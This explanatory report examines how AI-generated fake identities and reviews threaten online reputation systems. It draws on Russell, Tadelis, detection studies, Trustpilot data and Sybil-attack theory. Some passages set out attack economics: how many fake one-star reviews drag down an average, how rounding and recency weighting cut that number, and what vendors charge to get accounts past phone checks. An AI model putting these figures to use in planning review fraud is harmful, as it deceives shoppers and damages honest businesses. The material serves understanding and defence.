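# AI-generated fake identities and the corruption of online reputation systems

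## Russell's warning and how a reputation system can be corrupted

A reputation system gathers ratings, reviews, votes or endorsements and turns them into a public sign of whom or what to trust. Examples include the stars beside a product on Amazon and the percentage of positive feedback beside a seller's name on eBay. In a looser sense, so is the standing a news outlet has because other outlets and fact-checkers treat it as reliable. People in a small town can rely on acquaintance and gossip to decide whom to trust, but online buyers and sellers may live on different continents and never meet again, so they have to rely on ratings.

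A fake identity is an account presented as belonging to a person who does not exist. Anyone who controls enough of them can make it look as if many people share an opinion. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that AI can produce such identities by the million, and that this can break the systems people use to decide whom to believe online.

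### What a rating does for strangers

In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, the economist Steven Tadelis uses a single sale to illustrate the underlying problem. A buyer values an item at $25 and must pay $15 before the seller ships it. Shipping costs the seller $5. An honest seller ships the item and earns $10, while an opportunistic one keeps the $15 and sends nothing. If p is the probability that the seller is honest, the buyer's expected gain in dollars is 10p − 15(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.6. If fewer than six in ten sellers are honest, a sensible buyer won't buy, so honest sellers lose sales as well as dishonest ones.

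Suppose there is a second sale a month later, and the buyer can see how the first one went. A seller who cheats at once makes $15 and then nothing. A seller who ships the first time makes $10, looks honest, and can cheat for $15 in the second month. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, shipping the first item earns more when 10 + 15δ is more than 15, or when δ is above one third. Buyers can also be more trusting. For a very patient buyer, the share of honest sellers needed to make the first purchase worthwhile drops from 60 percent to about 43 percent. The second buyer doesn't have to be the same person as the first, as long as later buyers can look up what happened to earlier ones, as they can with a public rating.

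Tadelis does not calculate the effect of fake reviews, but his example can be extended to include them. Suppose the seller cheats the first buyer, then spends c dollars on fake praise to hide the complaint, so that the next buyer still pays. The seller makes 15 − c + 15δ, compared with 10 + 15δ from treating the first buyer honestly. Cheating is therefore more profitable if c is less than $5, the amount the seller saves by not shipping. By this calculation, a rating keeps an opportunistic seller honest only if faking it costs more than shipping the item.

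### What Russell wrote

Russell's warning takes up a few paragraphs of chapter 4, "Misuses of AI". On page 105 he discusses how to change people's behavior by changing the information around them. He notes that advertisers and propagandists have long done this, but AI systems can fit a message to one reader, track that reader's responses, and adjust. He then turns to fabricated video and audio and, on page 106, to fabricated people. He writes that AI systems can generate "millions of false identities". He uses the common name "bot armies" for large numbers of fake identities that software runs for one purpose. They can put out billions of comments, tweets and recommendations a day and swamp people's efforts to exchange truthful information. He writes that marketplaces that depend on reputation systems, such as eBay, Taobao and Amazon, are "constantly at war with bot armies".

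Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights promises security of person. On page 107, Russell proposes a mental counterpart, a right to mental security, by which he means the right to live in a largely true information environment. People tend to believe what they see and hear, and they trust family, friends, teachers and some of the media to report honestly, so they are poorly equipped to resist machine-generated falsehoods. However, Article 19 of the declaration protects the right to impart information, including false information, through any media. Democracies, especially the United States, have mostly been unwilling or constitutionally unable to forbid falsehoods on public matters. Russell considers their fear of government control over speech justified, but he thinks they have been naive to assume that the truth will win by itself.

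If the law will not remove falsehoods, companies and volunteers have to sort true from false. Their fact-checking sites, warning labels and links to approved sources all rely on what Russell calls circular reputation systems (p. 108), in which readers trust a source because other sources they trust vouch for it. Enough false information can reverse such a system, so that reliable sources lose their standing and unreliable ones gain it. Russell says this appears to be happening to CNN and Fox News in the United States, and he borrows the technologist Aviv Ovadya's word "infopocalypse" for the general collapse. To address this weakness, he proposes independent sources of fact and penalties for lying.

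Later readers can easily read more into these pages than Russell wrote. He does not single out AI-written reviews or estimate what share of false accounts or false ratings AI produces. He also offers no evidence that fake identities caused the loss of trust in CNN or Fox, which partisan hostility might explain just as well. On the corruption of marketplaces, his note on page 309 cites one work, Tadelis (2016), *Reputation and Feedback Systems in Online Platform Markets*, a survey of the economic literature that Tadelis later adapted into the chapter with the $15 sale.

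That chapter mentions bought reputations on eBay and a marketplace that sold fake ones to merchants on the Chinese platform Alibaba. But most of the distortion Tadelis describes comes from real customers. Among nearly two million eBay sellers, positive feedback averaged 99.3 percent and the median seller had 100 percent, yet buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative ratings. Many unhappy customers kept quiet in public, some for fear that the seller would retaliate. A score of 98 percent put a seller in the bottom tenth. The survey is good evidence that ratings can mislead, but it gives much less support to the idea of a war with bot armies.

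### The argument, premise by premise

Russell does not number his steps. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. AI makes fake identities, and plausible things for them to say, cheap at scale.
2. Reputation systems count voices without reliably knowing whose they are.
3. Where trust rests only on other trust, enough false voices can overturn it.

Therefore, reputation systems without protection will fail.

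The conclusion is a little stronger than Russell's, since he writes only that such systems *can* fail. Concluding that they will fail also requires that someone has a reason to attack them. For restaurants, there is good evidence of such a reason. Luca, in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, estimated that one extra star on the review site Yelp raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Yelp displayed a rounded average, so Luca could compare restaurants just below and just above a rounding threshold, which had nearly the same underlying score but different star ratings on the page. Only independent restaurants gained revenue, not chains, which diners already know.

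The premise that platforms count voices blindly is truer of some platforms than others. eBay takes feedback on a seller from the buyer in a completed transaction, within sixty days, so a fake reviewer there needs at least one sale. Amazon gives more weight to reviews from customers whose purchase it can confirm. Neither check shows whether the account holder is a real and separate person, or whether the seller arranged the purchase. Still, the premise fits an open comment box much better than it fits eBay.

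Trust resting on trust is different from a simple count. If fifty honest reviewers mark one another's reviews as helpful, and fifty fake ones do the same, each group's good reputation comes entirely from its own members. A newcomer who sees only the votes cannot tell the groups apart, and if the operator of the fakes adds fifty more, the dishonest group looks better supported. Someone outside both groups would have to test the product, but one laboratory test would settle the matter.

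Ordinary product ratings are less circular than that, because a customer who complains that a kettle leaks has seen it leak. Russell's remark about circularity concerns news and fact-checking and comes two pages after his remark about marketplaces, so connecting the two, as above, is an interpretation. Marketplace ratings can also be corrupted without any circularity if there are enough false ratings to outweigh the true ones in the average, and that number can be calculated.

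### The arithmetic of a star average

Suppose a product has n genuine reviews with an average of m stars, on the usual scale from one to five. Someone adds k fake five-star reviews. The new average is (nm + 5k)/(n + k). Set this equal to a target t and solve for k:

k = n(t − m)/(5 − t)

To drag the average *down* to t with fake one-star reviews, the same steps give:

k = n(m − t)/(t − 1)

With 100 genuine reviews, going from 4.0 to 4.5 takes 100 × 0.5/0.5, or 100 fakes. Going from 4.5 to 4.0 takes 100 × 0.5/3, which rounds up to 17. Each fake pulls on the average in proportion to its distance from the target. A five-star review lies only half a star above 4.5, while a one-star review lies three full stars below 4.0, so it pulls six times as hard. The same calculation for larger and smaller products gives:

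| Genuine reviews | Fake five-star reviews needed to go from 4.0 to 4.5 | Fake one-star reviews needed to go from 4.5 to 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,667 |

The number of fakes needed to shift an average rating grows in proportion to the number of genuine reviews. Two spiteful accounts can noticeably lower the rating of a new café with ten reviews, but doing the same to a product with ten thousand would take a sizable operation. Luca found that independent businesses gain most from a better rating, and these are often the ones with few reviews, which makes the problem worse. Rounding can further reduce the number of fakes needed. If a site rounds to the nearest half star, a restaurant with 100 reviews averaging 3.74 shows three and a half stars, and a single fake five-star review lifts the average past 3.75 and the display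 to four.

Attackers mostly promote themselves rather than sabotage rivals, though the numbers alone would suggest the opposite. Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas (2016), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility*, collected about 15,000 hotel reviews from Yelp as a stand-in for fakes, and found that 56 percent gave four or five stars while 29 percent gave one or two. They cite a likely explanation from Britain's competition authority: a business that attacks its rivals may have to work on dozens of pages instead of just its own, and runs a greater legal risk if discovered.

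Real platforms also depart from the plain average. Amazon says its star ratings are "not just a simple average" and that recent reviews and verified purchases count for more. The weight on verified purchases helps the defense. If an unverified review counted for a quarter of a verified one, an attacker without purchases would need 400 fakes instead of 100 to get from 4.0 to 4.5. (The quarter is only an illustration; Amazon's page gives no figures.)

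Giving recent reviews more weight can also help attackers, because every fake is new when it is posted. Lappas and colleagues give the example of a hotel with 1,000 reviews averaging four stars. It takes 500 one-star fakes to bring the hotel down to three stars, but only 50 if the site counts just the latest 100 reviews. They then simulated attacks using data from 4,709 hotels in 17 cities, counting how many fakes one hotel needed to become more visible to customers than a rival. In Los Angeles, assuming customers look at little beyond the top of the list, 50 well-chosen fakes were enough for 80 percent of the possible attacks on a ranking modeled on TripAdvisor's, which favored recent reviews. A ranking by plain average required about four times as many. The simulation left out filters and moderators, so it measures how vulnerable the ranking formulas are, not how often real attacks succeed.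 Lappas and colleagues also tested a simple fix: giving the newest batch of reviews less weight until the platform had time to examine them. With that change, even 1,000 fakes were enough for only about half of the attacks.

### The objection that reputation was always gamed

People have been corrupting reputation systems without AI for years, which is the obvious reply to Russell. In *Reputation in the Information Age*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2015) calls the gaming of reputation an eternal arms race in which "nothing is new". Amazon, eBay and Yelp had been fighting fake reviews for years when he wrote. Lappas and colleagues list some examples. Amazon sued 1,000 people in 2015 for offering to write fake reviews. Taiwan's trade regulator fined Samsung $340,000 for hiring firms to disparage its competitor HTC. An Italian magazine invented a restaurant and got it to the top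 of TripAdvisor's ranking for its area. Customers kept reading reviews despite this, and by 2015 TripAdvisor had gathered more than 250 million of them.

That record is useful evidence, but it shows that the platforms survived as businesses more than that their ratings stayed accurate. A site can succeed with misleading scores, as eBay did when its median seller had a score of 100 percent.

Russell's side of the argument has to rest on scale. On page 112 he explains that a process is scalable if one can do a million times more of it by buying a million times more hardware. He is discussing autonomous weapons, but the idea also applies to fake reviews. Every additional hundred reviews costs more in wages when people write them, but most of that expense disappears when software writes the reviews and runs the accounts. Schneier himself gives an example of how a change of scale can bring new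 kinds of attack. A small-town lender judged borrowers by personal reputation, which could not extend to strangers across a continent. Credit scores could, but they also made it possible to raise one's standing by breaking into a database. He adds that technology also changes how attacks are detected, and he does not predict whether attackers or defenders will come out ahead.

Before language models, attackers faced two constraints, according to Lappas and colleagues. Fake reviews had to be realistic yet different enough from one another to escape notice, which became harder as their number rose. A burst of new reviews also leaves a pattern in the traffic, however well each one is written. AI makes the writing easier but does much less to hide the burst, since a hotel that usually gets three reviews a week and suddenly gets a hundred looks suspicious whoever wrote them.

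## AI-written reviews: whether they can be spotted and how common they are

Language models can now write a review for a fake identity in seconds. Researchers have tried to find out whether anyone can tell such reviews from human ones and how many reach the public. Both questions are harder to answer because people often use "AI-generated" and "fake" as if they meant the same thing.

### AI-generated does not mean fake

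In an AI-generated review, a language model wrote the text. A fake review does not report a real experience of the product or service, whoever or whatever wrote it. Either can occur without the other:

| | A person wrote the text | A language model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The experience was real** | An ordinary customer review | A customer's complaint, reworded by a chatbot |
| **There was no real experience** | Praise from a paid reviewer who never used the product | Praise that software invents and posts from a fake account |

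Paid human reviewers are still common. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who use platforms such as Facebook to recruit people to give five-star reviews in return for free products or a commission. Software that perfectly recognized AI writing would not catch the reviews these people write themselves.

A hotel guest who finds mold in the bathroom might type a few angry lines in a second language and ask a chatbot to tidy them up. If the chatbot rewrites the whole text, the review is AI-generated but not fake, because the guest really stayed there, found mold, and wants to give one star. Deleting the review would make the hotel's rating less accurate.

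Becky Foley of the travel site Tripadvisor told CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from real travelers who want to sound more polished. Tripadvisor bans them anyway, because it does not want its pages to become "a sea of sameness". The ban may be a reasonable rule about style, but it does little to protect the accuracy of ratings.

The guest's review can still become partly false if the chatbot adds a rude receptionist who never existed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar risk when scientists review each other's papers. A model asked to polish a review may add new points if the reviewer doesn't tell it to preserve the content. So an honest customer has to check the polished text before posting it.

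### Can people or software recognize AI writing?

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested people and language models on the same 50 reviews. Half were genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half, with instructions to imitate real customers. The researchers based these instructions on a study of thousands of Amazon reviews, and asked for slang, uneven sentence lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

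In the first study, 288 adults in the United Kingdom read all 50 reviews and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as chance. They recognized 66 percent of the genuine reviews but only 36 percent of the AI-generated ones. Their average confidence was 67 percent, and the more confident participants were no more accurate than the rest.

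The second study gave the same task to seven language models, three times each. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6 to 50 percent. Half the reviews were genuine, so a model could score 50 percent by calling every review real, as Grok-3 did. The o1 model came close to doing the same, identifying its own writing only once in 75 attempts. On average, the seven models caught about 9 percent of the AI-generated reviews. DeepSeek-R1 labeled reviews fake more readily than the others, but it was no better at the task. It labeled 61 percent of the genuine reviews fake and only 31 percent of the AI-generated ones.

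A third study examined which review features misled the judges. People were suspicious of high ratings and strong praise, so they often doubted genuine five-star reviews and missed AI-generated complaints. The models tended to treat longer reviews as genuine, which made them more accurate on real reviews but less accurate on fake ones. The human weakness is more worrying for ratings, because a fake one-star review usually moves a high average much further than a fake five-star one does.

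These results are convincing about a shopper who reads one review at a time, but they are weaker evidence about what a platform can do. The test used only 25 AI-generated reviews from a single model, and the models acting as judges were given a plain question and no training for the task. Nobody could see the reviewer's account or when the reviews arrived.

Training can greatly improve detection. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) used six language models to produce 78,724 reviews from summaries of real Google Maps reviews. They trained a small language model to tell these reviews from human ones. On reviews it had not seen, this detector had an F1 score of 99.98 percent, a measure that combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It also scored above 99 percent on reviews by three models not in its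 training data, including reviews of only 20 to 100 words.

But the same detector scored 30 percent on Reddit posts, 36 percent on news articles and 41 percent on film reviews. The reviews by the three new models also came from the same 50 prompt templates as the training data, and Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may have learned quirks produced by those prompts. A seller of fake reviews would write different prompts, and could keep changing them until the reviews evaded the detector.

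Commercial detectors have also done well on academic peer reviews. Saha and colleagues took human reviews written before ChatGPT existed and produced AI versions with varying amounts of human input. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught 98.3 and 95.8 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews, respectively. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1 percent. After the researchers reworded AI-generated reviews to evade detection, Pangram still marked 93 percent as at least partly AI, and GPTZero marked 87 percent.

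The detectors had more trouble with human-written peer reviews that a model had only polished, the equivalent of the hotel guest's complaint. Pangram labeled 3.1 percent of them fully AI-generated, and GPTZero 3.4 percent. If customers polished ten million honest reviews a year with AI and a platform deleted every review such a detector flagged, a 3 percent error rate would remove 300,000 of them. The real number could be higher or lower, since short texts give a detector less evidence and customer reviews can be much shorter than these peer reviews, which averaged about 350 words. The genuine Amazon reviews in the test by Meng and colleagues averaged only 36.

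*Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that compares the opinions in peer reviews as well as their wording. Different AI models tend to make similar points about the same paper, while human reviewers raise more varied ones. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 3.5 percent of human reviews polished with AI, which *Sem-Detect* presents as evidence that detection can be fair to people who use AI legitimately. Saha and colleagues found almost the same error rate and concluded that no one can enforce a rule that allows polishing but forbids AI-generated content. The two papers disagree more about how many false accusations are acceptable than about how well detectors work. Product reviews pose a further problem because even a perfect detector of AI writing couldn't tell whether someone reviewing a hotel had stayed there.

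### What changed on Trustpilot when new models came out

Researchers can look for changes in reviews just after AI gets better or cheaper, without having to recognize AI writing. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) does this with 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies.

Trustpilot labels a review as verified when it can link the review to a confirmed transaction or other experience with the company. About 60 percent of the reviews in the data had this label. A verified customer may still have used a chatbot to write the review. Lerman and colleagues assume only that unverified reviews are much easier to fake with AI, and so should change more when the technology improves.

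They identified ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices for developers or released a new model. Four dates had only price cuts, four had only releases and two had both. For each date, they compared reviews from the seven days before with reviews from the seven days after, leaving out the day itself. The sample was about 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies.

They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones. If late deliveries annoy all customers equally, for example, both groups should become more negative and the subtraction should cancel that out. Unverified reviews were already about one star lower at the start. The method allows for such a gap but assumes it would have stayed steady without the new models or price cuts. Lerman and colleagues found no sign that the gap was already changing in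 the seven days before the events.

Afterwards, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to the verified one. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The average rating was lowest about three to five days after an event and then recovered.

These effects are statistically clear but very small. The weeks after the ten events contained roughly 560,000 unverified reviews, so a 0.34 percentage point increase in the one-star share amounts to about 1,900 extra one-star reviews, spread over more than 72,000 companies. This conversion is rough because the researchers averaged over companies and days rather than individual reviews. Lerman and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound on AI activity because it excludes people who already used AI before each event and reviews that Trustpilot had removed.

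New models accounted for most of the effect. Ratings changed clearly around the four release dates taken together, but not around the price cuts taken together, although they did shift after one cut in March 2023. The two dates with both a price cut and a release showed no notable effect. One likely reason the price cuts mattered less is that generating a review was already almost free. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so the text of an average 33-word Trustpilot review cost about a hundredth of a cent. Halving that price would hardly change anyone's plans, but a model that wrote more convincing reviews might.

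### Attacks on rivals, or better-written complaints?

Lerman and colleagues suspect that companies used the new models to attack competitors. Five-star reviews became less common, but they should have become more common if companies had mainly been praising themselves. Fake complaints are also harder to trace, since any of the target's rivals could have written them, while fake praise points to the company it benefits. A better model may help more with writing complaints than generic praise, because a believable complaint needs specific details.

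Among companies with at least 50 reviews, they found the largest effects at those with the fewest and the most. A few bad reviews can noticeably hurt a company with a short record, and taking even a small share of customers from a very large one may be worth the effort. After model releases, there were also more days when a single company received 20 to 99 unverified reviews. Such bursts look more like organized campaigns than many customers acting separately.

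Still, the theory fits poorly with what platforms report about fraud in general. On Tripadvisor, businesses promoting themselves accounted for 54 percent of fake reviews in 2024, according to Hospitality Today's *Trust in travel*. Both findings can be true if filters catch self-promotion more easily than attacks, since Lerman and colleagues saw only the reviews Trustpilot had left up. They can't rule out that the filters changed after the events, though they doubt a general change would have affected the smallest and largest companies most.

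Honest customers are another possible explanation. A new model attracts publicity, and some people with a grievance may try it out and write the complaint they had been putting off. Most of them use a chatbot app and never pay OpenAI's developer prices, so they would respond to new models but not to price cuts, which matches the data. Their reviews would be AI-generated but not fake. This explanation fits less well with the days on which one company received 20 or more reviews, unless that company had just let down many customers at once.

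Two other results make a large wave of AI-generated reviews less likely. First, the number of unverified reviews did not reliably rise compared with verified ones. Second, Lerman and colleagues found no significant change in how similar the texts were. They had expected AI-generated reviews to resemble one another, so they converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the average for its group. Skilled users may have varied their prompts, or there may have been too few AI-generated reviews to affect the measure.

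Another weakness is that the study has only four dates for new models on their own, so anything else that made unverified reviewers angrier in those weeks could look like an effect of AI. The last release was on December 18, 2024, and the following week included Christmas Day, when late parcels are a common complaint. But several rating measures also shifted after the releases in May, July and September, so Christmas cannot explain the whole pattern. The study is good evidence that something changed when new models appeared, but it does not identify any individual review as AI-generated or fake.

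### How many fake reviews there are

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), which covers the company's November 2026 transparency report. The removed reviews were 11 percent of the 70 million submitted. Automated systems made 91 percent of the removals, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). The total includes fake reviews of every kind, so it doesn't show how many a language model wrote.

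It also leaves open how many fakes are still on the site. That depends on the share Trustpilot catches, which no one outside the company can check from these figures. If every removed review really was fake, the possibilities look like this:

| Share of fakes caught | Fakes submitted | Fakes left on the site | Share of remaining reviews that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 8.2 million | 0.4 million | 0.7 percent |
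| 90 percent | 8.7 million | 0.9 million | 1.4 percent |
| 75 percent | 10.4 million | 2.6 million | 4.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 15.6 million | 7.8 million | 12.5 percent |

The 7.8 million removals could therefore mean that customers rarely see a fake review or that one review in eight is fake. A rise in removals also doesn't necessarily mean that there are more fakes. Trustpilot's automatic removals rose 53 percent in 2024, which the company attributed to better detection, according to TechInformed.

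Outside checks have found that some fakes get through. The British consumer organization Which? found a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, even though Trustpilot had put a warning about misleading behavior on its page. People who had never reviewed any other business left 91 percent of its five-star ratings. That is suspicious but not proof, since many honest customers only ever write one review. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Business Quarter reports that Trustpilot disputes the findings and plans to appeal.

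Tripadvisor (2025) reported removing 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024 and, in a separate count, 214,000 AI-generated ones. These are its latest figures, since its report comes out every two years. The two counts may overlap, but the AI-generated total is only about 8 percent of the fraudulent total. If Foley is right that most AI-generated reviews come from real travelers, most of the 214,000 were not fake. The count also leaves out AI-generated reviews that Tripadvisor failed to recognize, and the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missed.

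Companies that sell AI detectors publish much more dramatic numbers. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey of AI misuse, repeats an estimate by one such company, Originality.ai, that AI-generated Google reviews increased by 3,333 percent between 2019 and 2025. This roughly 34-fold increase could be a rise from 0.1 to 3.4 percent of reviews or from 1 to 34 percent. The 2019 baseline is also doubtful, because few customers had access to a capable language model then and many of the reviews flagged for that year may have been false alarms.

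Pangram, another seller of detectors, estimated that AI had written 21 percent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Saha and colleagues warn that this figure probably includes reviews that people wrote with only some help from AI. Estimates for Google or Amazon reviews can go wrong in the same way, by counting honest complaints that customers had a chatbot tidy up.

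## Fake identities: what they cost and what AI adds

On a site that allows one rating per account, a seller who wants a hundred extra five-star ratings needs a hundred accounts, however quickly a chatbot can write the reviews. The price of accounts therefore matters at least as much as the cost of writing the text.

### Which accounts are fake identities

Many accounts without a real name are not fake identities. A patient who joins an HIV support forum as "bluebird" is one real person with one account. In *Online Masquerade*, Véliz defends pseudonyms because they protect people who might suffer for what they say, although wrongdoers also abuse them.

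An AI agent that openly posts a review for its user, from the user's own account, is not a fake identity, because the account still belongs to one real person. Ten agents posting for that user under ten invented names would be ten fake identities.

The trade in paid reviews is harder to classify because it does not always involve fake identities. Osborne, writing for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes specialized websites that coordinate "individuals or bots" to post the reviews. The bots need fake identities, but a recruited individual may post a fake review from a genuine account. If the recruit opens more accounts in invented names, those are fake identities too.

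If a platform could confirm that every account belonged to a separate real person, it would stop the bots and the nine extra accounts, but not the recruit. This check would still make attacks more expensive, because a broker would have to find and pay a hundred people to get a hundred reviews. There may be plenty of buyers even at the higher price. Osborne notes that honest sellers who lose business to rivals with bought ratings have little recourse and are tempted to buy ratings themselves.

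### One participant posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence over a system by posing as many separate participants. The term comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about networks of computers that store files for one another. These networks keep copies of each file on several machines in case one fails or its operator cheats. If three of those machines are really one machine under three names, the extra copies give no protection. Similarly, fifty good reviews are more reassuring than one only if fifty different people wrote them.

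Douceur asked how a computer could tell, without a trusted authority, whether two distant strangers are separate participants. The only direct way is to set a task that one participant could not do alone, such as a hard calculation with a time limit. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, and if an old laptop can pass, someone with the power of a thousand old laptops can pass under a thousand names. Everyone also has to take the test at the same moment, because otherwise a single machine can pass it repeatedly under different names.

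Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a network admits anyone vouched for by ten existing members, an attacker who gets ten fake members admitted can use them to vouch for ten thousand more. Douceur concluded that large open networks can't realistically prevent Sybil attacks unless a central authority certifies identities, even if only as a side effect of other work. Phone companies play this role for many websites, which require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number.

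### Why endorsements alone cannot expose the fakes

In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that if a reputation measure treats all participants alike, studying who endorses whom cannot expose the fakes already on a platform. Traupman explains that under this condition, reputations stay the same when the participants are relabeled, so a score depends only on the pattern of endorsements.

Suppose Ben and Carla endorse Ana, and Ana endorses both of them. An attacker creates Xena, Yann and Zoe, has Yann and Zoe endorse Xena, and has Xena endorse both of them. No one endorses anyone in the other group. If Ana swaps names with Xena, Ben with Yann and Carla with Zoe, the pattern of endorsements stays the same. A measure that uses only this pattern must give Ana and Xena the same score, so the attacker's account ties for first place. An attacker can copy a network of any size this way, using one fake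 account per honest member.

Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no such measure can fully protect its rankings even if the attacker can add only one extra account. This result applies to PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages by their links.

The solution is to treat participants unequally by starting from someone already known to be honest. One method, max-flow, treats endorsements as pipes of fixed width and scores each participant by how much water can reach them from the starting point. If Ana is the starting point, Xena scores zero because no pipe connects the two groups. If Xena tricks Ben into endorsing her with a pipe of width 2, neither she nor any account reached through her can score more than 2, however many accounts the attacker adds.

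That limit applies to each account separately. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can still profit from many fakes with modest scores, because their combined score has no limit. This is a serious gap for a review site, where every extra account can add another rating to the average.

Someone also has to choose the starting point. A newcomer who starts from Xena will find Xena's friends trustworthy and Ana's group worthless. Endorsements cannot settle that choice, and this problem is a formal version of Russell's worry about circular reputation. But the theorem covers only systems that rely on endorsements. A real platform may also know who paid for a product and how long an account has existed, and can use that information to treat accounts differently.

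Customers' own experience can help as well. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system that works well even when most of its users are malicious. After each interaction, the user receives a payoff between −1 and 1, such as the enjoyment of a good meal or the annoyance of a bad one. Honest users soon choose almost as well as they would if the malicious ones were absent. But this takes a certain number of interactions, and a few bad recommendations along the way are tolerable for someone who orders lunch every day but not for someone who hires a roofer once in twenty years.

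### Starting again under a new name

A single fake identity can also be useful. A seller with a bad record can close the account and open a new one, a tactic that *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group.

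Friedman and Resnick analyze the problem with a simple game between strangers. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Other players can punish a cheater in the next round if names are permanent, but a cheater who can freely change names can take 2 points, return as a newcomer and do it again.

A community can respond by penalizing newcomers. Suppose established members cheat every newcomer once, so that each newcomer loses 1 point. Someone who cheats and then returns under a new name now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point over two rounds, while an honest member earns 1 + 1 = 2. Cheating is no longer worthwhile for anyone likely to stay, but honest newcomers are penalized too. Each meeting between a newcomer and an established member also produces only 1 point in total instead of 2.

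Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement in their model can do much better if there are even a few malicious players or occasional mistakes. They also describe a real support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After an impostor deceived the group, it began checking that members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. An entry fee would avoid this but would exclude people who have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, an idea similar to later proposals for personhood credentials.

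AI could weaken the protection that dues provide. Someone who has spent a month earning a good reputation with helpful comments has a reason to protect it. If software can write the comments for a thousand accounts at once, losing one account matters much less, and a long, friendly record is weaker evidence of effort.

### The price of a fake review

An average Trustpilot review has 33 words, or about 45 tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 at $0.0006 per 1,000 tokens of output, according to the price list in Lerman and colleagues. At that price, a thousand average-length reviews cost 2.7 cents to write. Adding 500 tokens of instructions for each review would raise the total to about 10 cents.

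The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge to get a fake account past phone verification on more than 500 platforms. The vendors run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and can use one card on hundreds of platforms. The researchers published prices for the year to July 2025 in *Science*.

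| What the attacker buys | Price of one | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a review, GPT-4o mini | $0.00003 | $0.03 |
| **Phone check, global average by platform** | | |
| Meta or Shopify | $0.08 | $80 |
| X or Instagram | $0.10 | $100 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn | $0.11 | $110 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $120 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $890 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1,020 |
| **Phone check, average by country** | | |
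| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |

An Amazon phone check costs more than 4,000 times as much as the text of a review, so the choice of model hardly affects the comparison. Even with the larger GPT-4o, at its August 2024 price, a thousand reviews would cost only 45 cents. Where each account gets one vote, the number of accounts, rather than the writing, limits what an attacker can do.

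But accounts are cheap too. Lowering a product with 100 genuine reviews from 4.5 stars to 4.0 takes 17 fake one-star reviews, and the Amazon phone checks for that many accounts cost about $2. The seller in Tadelis's example saves $5 by not shipping an item, which would pay for 41 phone checks.

These are minimum costs. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Much of the difference came from physical SIM cards, whose numbers are harder for platforms to distinguish from an ordinary customer's than virtual numbers are. If the vendor charges the average American price even for failures, a working account would cost $1.24 from the worse provider and at most 29 cents from the better one. If the platform then removes nine accounts in ten, each surviving account costs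 ten times as much.

The attacker's costs therefore depend partly on how hard a platform looks for fakes. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, according to Osborne. The Bureau has made no finding against the company.

Requiring people to buy the product can add far more to the cost. A seller who orders a $20 kettle from their own shop gets most of the money back but still pays the platform's commission, and perhaps postage. If those come to $4, that is more than thirty times the cost of the Amazon phone check.

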